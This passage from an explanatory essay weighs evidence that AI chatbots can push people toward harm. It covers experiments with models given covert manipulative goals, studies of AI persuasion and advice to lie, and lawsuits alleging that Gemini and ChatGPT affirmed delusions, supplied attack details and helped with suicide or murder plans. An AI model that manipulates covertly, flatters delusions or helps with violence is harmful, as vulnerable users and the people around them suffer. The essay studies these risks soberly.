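A private home has few of these barriers. The person who reads the advice usually also approves it, carries it out and maintains the equipment, so if they believe wrong advice, there may be nobody else to catch the mistake. There may be no mechanical check either, since the owner of a table saw can take off its guard and a child-resistant cap does not stop an adult. Cars have more protection, including driver licensing and, in newer models, automatic braking, but nobody has to approve a trip and no interlock can recognize every dangerous use of a steering wheel.

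If the only barrier at home is the reader's own judgment, and it fails 1 time in 10, a thousand dangerous instructions would cause 100 accidents. At the plant, with independent barriers, they would cause an average of 0.005. An industrial accident could kill far more people, but even if it killed a thousand and each home accident killed one, the expected toll would be 5 deaths at the plant and 100 in the homes. If one false belief could disable all the plant's barriers, as in the sensor example, the plant's expected toll would rise to about 3,600. A shutdown that nobody in the control room can bypass would reduce it to about 12.

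A guarded plant is therefore a harder target only if at least one of its barriers works regardless of what the staff believe. Small or badly run sites may have no such barrier. Cars, power tools and medicines almost never have one that covers every dangerous use, and far more people have access to them than to an industrial control room.

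## What experiments show about AI changing what people do

People who follow a machine's wrong advice usually want the right answer and believe the machine has it. The third premise of the argument is the stronger claim that AI can influence people at least as well as the callers and correspondents who have talked others into doing harm. Researchers have tested parts of this premise by randomly assigning some people to talk with an AI and comparing their actions with those of others. Unlike reports of the telephone hoaxes, these experiments also count the people who were not influenced.

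### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran the broadest test of AI manipulation, with nine studies on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Of the 10,101 participants, 6,812 chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The other 3,289, the control group, read information cards instead.

In about half of the chats, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the rest, they gave it a covert goal but no techniques, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The cards participants read for comparison were also one-sided, so a chatbot that did no better than the cards may still have changed some minds.

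Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave it again after the chat or the cards. They then had two chances to act:

- In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group.
- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus of about a dollar on their strategy.
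- In the health studies, they compared two supplements, one of them stronger but with more side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

The results are odds ratios. In finance, 327 people who started out preferring the other fund switched after talking with the model instructed to manipulate, and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. In the card group, 153 switched and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4, where 1 would mean no difference. The share who switched was 65 percent with the model and 35 percent in the card group, so the odds ratio does not mean that 3.4 times as many people switched.

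In each cell below, the first number is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model with only a covert goal. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the side the AI or cards favored | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Moved much further toward a side they already leaned to | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
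| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model generally changed opinions more than actions. About 40 percent of people signed the petition after talking with the model told to manipulate them, compared with 34 percent after reading the cards. This difference may overstate the effect on willingness to act. Each person received a petition that matched their final opinion, so some of the extra signatures may reflect how many people the model had persuaded.

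On health, the subject closest to physical harm, the model had no detectable effect on either action. When given only a covert goal, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics made the model duller to talk to, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. But the health cards, which supposedly contained reviews from focus groups, also changed more minds than the finance or policy cards. The weak result therefore reflects more persuasive cards as well as a less persuasive chatbot, and it does not show that people are hard to mislead about health.

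Results also differed by country. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or the US to take the actions, although fewer of them had strengthened their opinions. Results from one country may therefore not hold in another.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, though only in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when its instructions gave it only the covert goal of winning people over. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups.

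On public policy, the version that used these cues more than three times as often did not differ significantly from the other on any of the four outcomes. It should have been more effective if the cues were what changed people's minds. In individual conversations, people were less likely to come around to the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely if it had maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

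These correlations do not show that fear backfires, because the model may have used fear with people who were already resisting. The counts are also rough. The language model that made them was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a set of difficult ones. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a model's safety by its transcripts alone. A model that rarely uses recognizable manipulative techniques may influence people as much as one that uses them often.

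### Debate champions, canvassers and real petitions

The third premise compares AI with people, but the DeepMind studies compared it with cards. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people in text conversations whose participants did not know which they were talking with. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated individual effect above the AI's average.

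The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made only about 12 and lost its advantage. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner gave them false information. A chatbot that confidently supplies many reasons for a dangerous belief could therefore be persuasive even if most of the reasons are wrong.

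To test whether conversations changed what people did, the researchers recruited 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the researchers offered donors a new £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. This fading is more reassuring about elections, where an opinion has to last until people vote, than about impulsive and irreversible acts, where someone needs to be persuaded only briefly.

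In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations about a neutral topic. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. An approach based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting people to sign.

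The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but it increased signing mostly among people who did. This suggests that an AI can get people to act without giving them a new motive. Someone who already resents a neighbor, for example, may need only encouragement to harm them. However, the AI had little effect in this experiment when acting took effort. Participants could raise money for the cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

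### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a conversation in which the AI tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they gave some of the voters a version that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

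Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, a change that could easily be due to chance. The effect on a more sensitive three-question scale was small but statistically significant, but one open conversation moved support by 21 points.

A major reason for the difference is that the topic rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people who had the covert version never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. When the topic did come up, the chatbot typically devoted about 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People also seem to have noticed something, since those with the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing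 to keep using it.

Rarity does not fully explain the gap, because even after adjusting for people who never encountered the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated that its effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Timing probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, but possibly weeks after the last covert mention. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times the overall average, though still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly choose who had a recent opening.

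The experiment is good evidence that a company would have trouble quietly changing the public's politics through a chatbot's occasional remarks. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot's influence on someone who asks it every night whether the neighbors are poisoning the air. That person raises the topic, so the chatbot can discuss it each time, and at length, without seeming to push an agenda.

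### Advice to lie and advice about giving

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether AI could get people to do something they knew was wrong, rather than something many people approve of, such as signing a petition or giving to charity. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point was worth 50 pence, though only one person in ten would receive the money. The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports would average 3.5.

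People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. Those who read a short AI-written text encouraging dishonesty reported an average of 4.59, more than doubling the exaggeration. Human-written advice to lie had almost the same effect (4.58). Advice to be honest made no detectable difference, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People who were told that an AI had written the advice to lie still exaggerated about as much, reporting an average of 4.61.

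The AI in this experiment was GPT-J, which is small and primitive by today's standards. Its advice was a single block of text, and the researchers had screened the texts for coherence. An earlier version, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), used the even weaker GPT-2 and found a rise from 4.22 to 4.99. Evidently, an AI doesn't need great persuasive skill when people stand to gain from following its advice. Participants may have wanted an excuse more than an argument, and those who read dishonest advice did consider lying more justifiable than those who read honest advice did. But they also accepted most of the responsibility for what they reported. The lie cost the researchers a few pounds at most, and many people who would misreport a die roll would never injure anyone.

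A newer experiment found no such effect when the AI had no instructions to push people in either direction. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. With roughly 150 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

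This experiment resembles everyday chatbot use more closely than the others because its AI, like most chatbots, had no covert goal. The AI affirmed what the person was planning in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and it never challenged a plan outright. People mostly did what they had originally intended. That is harmless when they are choosing how to split a prize, but an adviser that leaves plans unchanged offers no protection when a plan is dangerous.

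People may also be more willing to cheat when an AI does it for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people requested more cheating when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. Machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions, and explicit prohibitions usually reduced this but did not eliminate it. These findings mainly concern AI agents rather than text-only systems.

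### The experiment that nobody can run

The most direct test of the third premise would be to have an AI urge volunteers to hurt someone and count how many did, but no responsible ethics board would allow it. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they used small, apparent losses. Milgram faked the victim's pain, but researchers no longer repeat his full procedure. King, writing for Google DeepMind, notes that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior outside it, and that the company is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations.

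The stakes in these experiments were very small. In most of them, participants risked a few dollars or a signature, and even the £97 prize was money they had only a chance of winning. Most participants were paid volunteers, and none of the studies deliberately recruited people who were psychotic, suicidal or in the middle of a violent quarrel. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing. Most conversations lasted minutes. Velez and colleagues followed people for months, but those given the covert version had only about two or three conversations each that mentioned basic income.

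Some of these limits make AI look more influential than it is. Participants were paid to pay attention, had little to lose and may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Others make it look less influential. Participants usually had no history with the AI, and it had no time to learn what they feared or become their main confidant.

Sample size is another obstacle. Suppose ethics allowed an experiment in which an AI urged all 6,812 people who talked with it in the DeepMind studies to commit a violent act, and none did. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,300, because at that rate about 5 percent of groups this size would include no one who committed the act. Among a billion users, that rate would mean more than 400,000 people. An experiment with thousands of participants can measure an average shift in opinion very precisely and still reveal almost nothing about rare dangerous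 reactions.

### What a signature implies about violence

In a few minutes, using only text, AI systems got strangers to give away money, sign petitions and tell lies for small sums. They also outperformed people who persuade for a living. If brief contact can change small acts, longer and more intimate contact might change larger ones, particularly in people who already want to act.

Skeptics could argue that small acts are easy to influence because they are small. Signing a petition takes a minute and hurts nobody. To commit violence, a person has to overcome empathy, fear of punishment and their idea of who they are, and none of the experiments tested those barriers. AI's influence also seems to weaken for acts far less serious than violence. It had no detectable effect on the health actions, barely increased the number of clicks and left donations from the lottery prize roughly unchanged.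 Its greatest advantage over people was in supplying information quickly, but a lack of information rarely stops someone from attacking a neighbor.

The skeptics are right that these effects cannot be extrapolated to violence. Nobody knows how much less a conversation influences people as the act becomes more serious, so a 20-point rise in petition signing cannot be used to estimate a rise in assaults. The direct comparisons between AI and people are more relevant to the third premise. AI did better than debaters and canvassers, and about as well as human advisers at encouraging lies. However, Maier and colleagues cite a study of economic games in which human advice led to more generous behavior than AI advice did.

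Even these comparisons leave out the kinds of people who have talked others into serious harm. The debaters had good arguments, but the restaurant caller posed as a police officer, and Michelle Carter had the trust of someone who had confided in her for years. The experiments strongly support the premise for arguments and brief advice. They have hardly tested it for influence that comes from trust built over months, which is the kind a companion chatbot is most likely to have.

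## Cases in which a chatbot's words preceded violence or suicide

Most of the evidence about how chatbots influence people who have come to trust them over months comes from lawsuits over deaths and attacks that followed long conversations. In a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, the plaintiff gives one side's account and quotes the messages that support it. If the company asks a judge to dismiss the case, the judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy, so a family can win that ruling without proving what the chatbot did.

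One family alleges that a chatbot supplied a plan for violence. Others allege that a chatbot strengthened a delusion or encouraged a suicide. In several cases, someone who already meant to do harm seems to have used the chatbot for help or confided in it.

### Gemini and the truck near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, at first used Google's Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with his writing. His father's lawsuit alleges that two months of conversations ended in four days of violent missions and then suicide (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, 2026). The family's lawyer said Gavalas was going through a divorce and had turned to Gemini for comfort (O'Brien, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*, 2026). He talked with the chatbot by voice and called it his wife. Eventually he became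 convinced that it was a conscious being, held captive in a warehouse close to the Miami airport.

In late September 2025, Gavalas drove to the airport's cargo area with knives and tactical gear. According to the complaint, which Peter Beck of the news site Court Watch describes in detail, Gemini had given him the site's coordinates and information about a truck carrying a humanoid robot. He planned to intercept and destroy the truck, killing the driver and any witnesses. No truck came. Gemini then allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and called off the mission. Three days later, he killed himself, believing he would join Gemini in another world. According to the complaint, he told Gemini that he was terrified of dying, and it reassured him and helped him write a suicide note.

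If this account is accurate, Gemini did more than agree with Gavalas. He might have imagined a conspiracy by himself, but he would have had no reason to wait there for that truck without the details Gemini allegedly supplied. Gemini also allegedly claimed to have hacked into a government server. A chatbot usually lacks the authority of a caller who poses as a police officer, but Gemini may have gained similar authority because Gavalas thought it was a superintelligent being.

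Nobody else was hurt because the truck did not exist. Plans based on invented facts will often fail for this reason, but not reliably, since an armed man looking for a truck may find a real one.

Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm. It said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, but that AI models are not perfect. On May 15, 2026, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's constantly changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google also wrote that Gemini had once tried to end a conversation out of concern for Gavalas's safety, and that he replied that it had misinterpreted him. The judge had not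 yet ruled on the motion when Beck wrote about the case.

Both sides' accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and continue the fantasy in the next. A hotline is also a weak safeguard for someone who believes the government is hunting him, because he has to trust strangers enough to call.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked with ChatGPT for months and posted several hours of videos of the conversations on YouTube, so part of the transcript is public. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill and had a divine purpose. The chatbot also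 affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

The case closely resembles the hypothetical one of the woman who thought her neighbor was poisoning the ventilation. The suspicions seem to have begun with Soelberg, since even his mother's estate describes ChatGPT as accepting the "seeds" of his delusions and building on them. The public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself, but as in the hypothetical case, ChatGPT could have contributed without mentioning violence. The estate alleges that OpenAI has declined to provide the full history, and the remaining messages could show that ChatGPT played a larger or smaller role than the public chats suggest.

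Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025. It was the first wrongful death suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. Later that month, the administrator of the estate of Soelberg, the killer, sued OpenAI in federal court. Both estates blame GPT-4o, which Adams's estate calls deliberately sycophantic. In its first statement, OpenAI did not address the merits of the claims but said it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognize distress and calm such conversations. In August 2025, it had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had designed partly to be less sycophantic.

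In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the case brought by Soelberg's estate while the state case continued. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had called the two cases too similar. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. Seeborg wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI might also have known about one of these risks and not the other.

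The hardest question for both estates is what Soelberg would have done without ChatGPT. Adams's estate says he was already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o, and some people with paranoid delusions attack relatives without encouragement.

### How a delusion can grow in a long conversation

Psychiatrists have long known that one person can come to share another's delusion, a condition they call folie à deux. It typically develops between two people who are close to each other and see few others. In 2025 Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues argued that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree, treats it as reasonable and adds an explanation. The user takes this as independent confirmation and returns with a stronger version. The transcript now contains more of the delusion, so the chatbot's next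 answer is likely to go further.

A simple calculation shows how fast this can work. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a coworker is following him, which is the same as odds of 1 to 19. He describes one incident after another to a chatbot, and it always agrees that the incident is suspicious. He assumes that the chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to agree if he is right as if he is wrong, so each reply multiplies his odds by 1.5. After 15 replies, his odds are:

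1/19 × 1.5^15 ≈ 23 to 1, or a 96 percent chance.

If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not his belief was true, its replies are not evidence, and he should still put the chance at 5 percent. His only error was to assume otherwise. In 2026 Kartik Chandra and colleagues analyzed a more complete model of this kind and found that even a perfectly rational simulated user could become confident of something false. This still happened when the simulated chatbot could make only true statements, because it could choose the ones that favored the user's belief. It also happened when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic.

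Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, went through such a spiral in May 2025 after asking ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, he became convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened the security of the internet. The New York Times analyzed the full transcript that August and found that he had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it had reassured him each time. He stopped believing in his discovery after he described the theory to Gemini, which had no access to the earlier conversation and told him the theory was almost certainly false. Brooks is a plaintiff in one of seven suits that the Tech Justice Law Project and another group filed against OpenAI on November 6, 2025. Four of the suits concern suicides, and three concern people who survived delusions.

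Clinical reports add medical details that lawsuits often lack. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chat logs, in which the chatbot told her she was not crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment and relapsed a few months later, again after losing sleep.

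In 2025, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London collected more than a dozen published accounts and found three common themes: a spiritual awakening or special mission, a chatbot that seems conscious or godlike, and a romance with the chatbot. The complaint about Gavalas contains all three. The researchers also described a typical progression in which people first use a chatbot for everyday tasks, come to trust it, and then ask it about personal or philosophical matters. Trust gained through tasks such as writing an email can therefore make people more likely to believe a chatbot when it later supports a delusion.

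In 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford studied the largest collection of transcripts, which contains 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. Declarations of love and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people may reach them only after talking for a long time.

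The clinical papers also leave cause and effect uncertain. A person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause. The cases were also selected because something had gone wrong. The papers show how a chatbot can take part in a delusion and make it more detailed, but not how often chatbot use makes someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

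### Teenagers who died, and whether a chatbot's words are speech

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), which also represents Adams's estate and Gavalas's father, alleges that the chatbot made Raine psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. According to the complaint, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. This allegation is especially serious because it concerns a time when he was undecided and his family could have intervened.

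OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It told the court that Raine had misused ChatGPT, had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and had received more than 100 messages directing him to seek help. If true, these claims would not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death, since a chatbot could direct someone to help many times and later encourage suicide. But they would make it harder to argue that ChatGPT generally pushed him toward death, and a jury would need the whole transcript to weigh them.

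The chatbot's last words were more ambiguous in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones*. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that he killed himself in February 2024, moments after telling the chatbot that he would "come home right now." According to his mother's complaint, the chatbot had told him to come home. That invitation is harmless out of context, but a boy who wanted to leave his life and join the character could take it as encouragement to kill himself, and the model had no reliable way to tell which meaning he had in mind.

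His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, much as courts have usually protected books, films and games from lawsuits over what audiences did afterward. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected the argument at that stage of the case. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, but she did not rule out that they could be.

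Conway also allowed the product liability claims to continue. Product liability law covers a faulty car, but courts have usually held that it does not cover the ideas in a book. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* explains that she treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." A missing age check, for example, would be a defect regardless of what the chatbot said. The distinction is harder to apply to sycophancy, which is part of the design but reaches users only through the chatbot's words. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), Conway let the wrongful death claim and most others proceed but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

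No higher court will review this reasoning in Garcia's case. On January 7, 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle suits by the families of several underage users, including two teenagers who had killed themselves, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The settlement left the legal status of chatbot output open, and no trial tested whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

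Parents in North Carolina sued Google on November 4, 2026, over Gemini's conversations with their 13-year-old daughter, whom they call Emma. *Emma v. Google* (2026), by the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, alleges that Gemini diagnosed a well-adjusted child with several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide, and coached her to hide her distress. By March 2026, she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. According to *Lawsuit Claims Student's Google AI Use Turned Into 'Life-Threatening Obsession'* (Yildirim, 2026), her parents say they did not know she had access to any chatbot, since she used it only on a laptop her school required. That would have kept them from intervening, and parents are among the most important checks on what a child does.

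### People who already intended harm

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Beck writes that the 20-year-old charged in the shooting had reportedly told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed, that others had bullied him and that women had rejected him. These messages do not show that ChatGPT gave him the idea for the shooting or made him more willing to carry it out.

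The Tumbler Ridge case is mainly about what OpenAI should have done with the information it had about a user who later killed people. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" and banned it, but she opened another. The company told reporters that it had considered alerting the police at the time. In seven lawsuits that Edelson PC filed on April 29, 2026, families allege that a safety team judged her a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not contact the police, and its CEO, Sam Altman, has apologized.

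These families could win on negligence without proving that ChatGPT changed her mind, if they show that OpenAI had a duty to warn and that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. Psychotherapists in California have had a related duty since the 1970s, when the state's highest court held that they must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Whether a technology company has such a duty is a separate question from whether text can manipulate people.

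The North Carolina murder-plot suit involves both issues. James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his claims that ChatGPT fueled his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and planned to leave her with nothing in a divorce, and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment. In Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, Gates calls the chatbot an "echo chamber," and OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police.

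If his wife had decided to kill him before she asked for a plan, the plan would be enabling information for a would-be murderer. If ChatGPT persuaded her that he was a danger to her, the case would also involve influence. The order of the messages should help a court decide which happened. Even if she had already decided, her choice of confidant can matter, because a friend who hears about a murder plan will usually object, and a chatbot that treats it as an ordinary project removes that check.

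### Ninety thousand deaths to compare with

All of these cases begin with someone who used a chatbot and later died or attacked someone. That sequence proves very little. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. If a billion chatbot users die by suicide at the same rate, the number of deaths in a year is:

1,000,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 90,000.

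That is almost 250 a day. If they all used the chatbot every day, each of these suicides would come within a day of a conversation with it, even if it had no effect on anyone. Many of these people would have mentioned their despair to it, because people often tell someone. The number would be higher at the American rate of about 14 in 100,000.

A transcript can separate causes from coincidences much better than timing can. Suppose that the chatbot caused 90 of the 90,000 deaths, meaning that those 90 people would have lived if they had never used it. Suppose also that 80 percent of the 90 had told it about suicidal thoughts, compared with 10 percent of the others, and that it had repeatedly encouraged suicide in half of the 90 cases but only 1 in 10,000 of the others. These figures are invented, but they show how the evidence works:

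| What investigators find | Deaths the chatbot caused | Other deaths | Share it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person used the chatbot | 90 | 89,910 | 0.1% |
| The person told it about suicidal thoughts | 72 | 8,991 | 0.8% |
| It repeatedly encouraged suicide | 45 | 9 | 83% |

The last row is strong evidence only because such encouragement is very rare among the other deaths. If the chatbot had encouraged suicide in 1 percent of those, there would be about 900 such transcripts instead of 9, and the share of deaths with such transcripts that it caused would fall from 83 percent to about 5 percent. Families and their lawyers cannot calculate this from the cases they have, because they see only the conversations of people who died, not of those who received similar replies and lived. Companies have the records to make the comparison.

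Besides encouragement, it matters who first mentioned the harmful idea, whether the person was wavering, and what changed after the chatbot replied. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, for example, the judge relied on what Carter did after Roy had stopped. It also matters whether the act depended on something that only the chatbot supplied. The evidence that Gemini caused Gavalas's trip to the airport is therefore better than the evidence that it caused his suicide. The coordinates and the truck allegedly came from Gemini, so he would almost certainly not have made that trip without it, but a man in his condition might have killed himself for other reasons. For Soelberg, the public chats are good evidence that ChatGPT strengthened his beliefs and weaker evidence that those beliefs would have been harmless without it.

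The law may require less than this. In California, where most of these suits are pending, a plaintiff in a negligence case generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause. An illness and a chatbot could both be substantial factors in the same harm.

### What the companies' records show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Another 0.15 percent showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change considerably.

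These figures measure how many troubled people talk to ChatGPT, but not how many it made worse. They also show why a company can't simply call the authorities whenever someone seems to be planning suicide. At a rate of 9 in 100,000 a year, about 1,400 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a week. Even if all of them had shown signs of planning it, more than 99.8 percent of the users who showed such signs would not have died that week. Violence is even harder to predict because it is rarer.

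The same figures mean that small differences in how a model replies affect many people. OpenAI reported that in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. In conversations that suggested psychosis or mania, the score rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so its models would fail less often in ordinary use. It is also uncertain what counts as a good answer, since mental health professionals who rated the models' replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

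In January 2026, Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs about reality, lead them to judgments that were not their own, or get them to act against their own values. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, often because Claude had confirmed speculative or unfalsifiable claims. About 1 in 6,000 had a severe potential to get users to act against their values. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include almost 17,000 such cases.

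The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers usually could not find out what people did after a conversation ended. Most of the distorted actions were far less serious than violence. Some users, for example, sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then regretted sending it. But users tended to rate conversations with potential for harm more favorably than others, which is consistent with the experiments in which people trusted flattering models more. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

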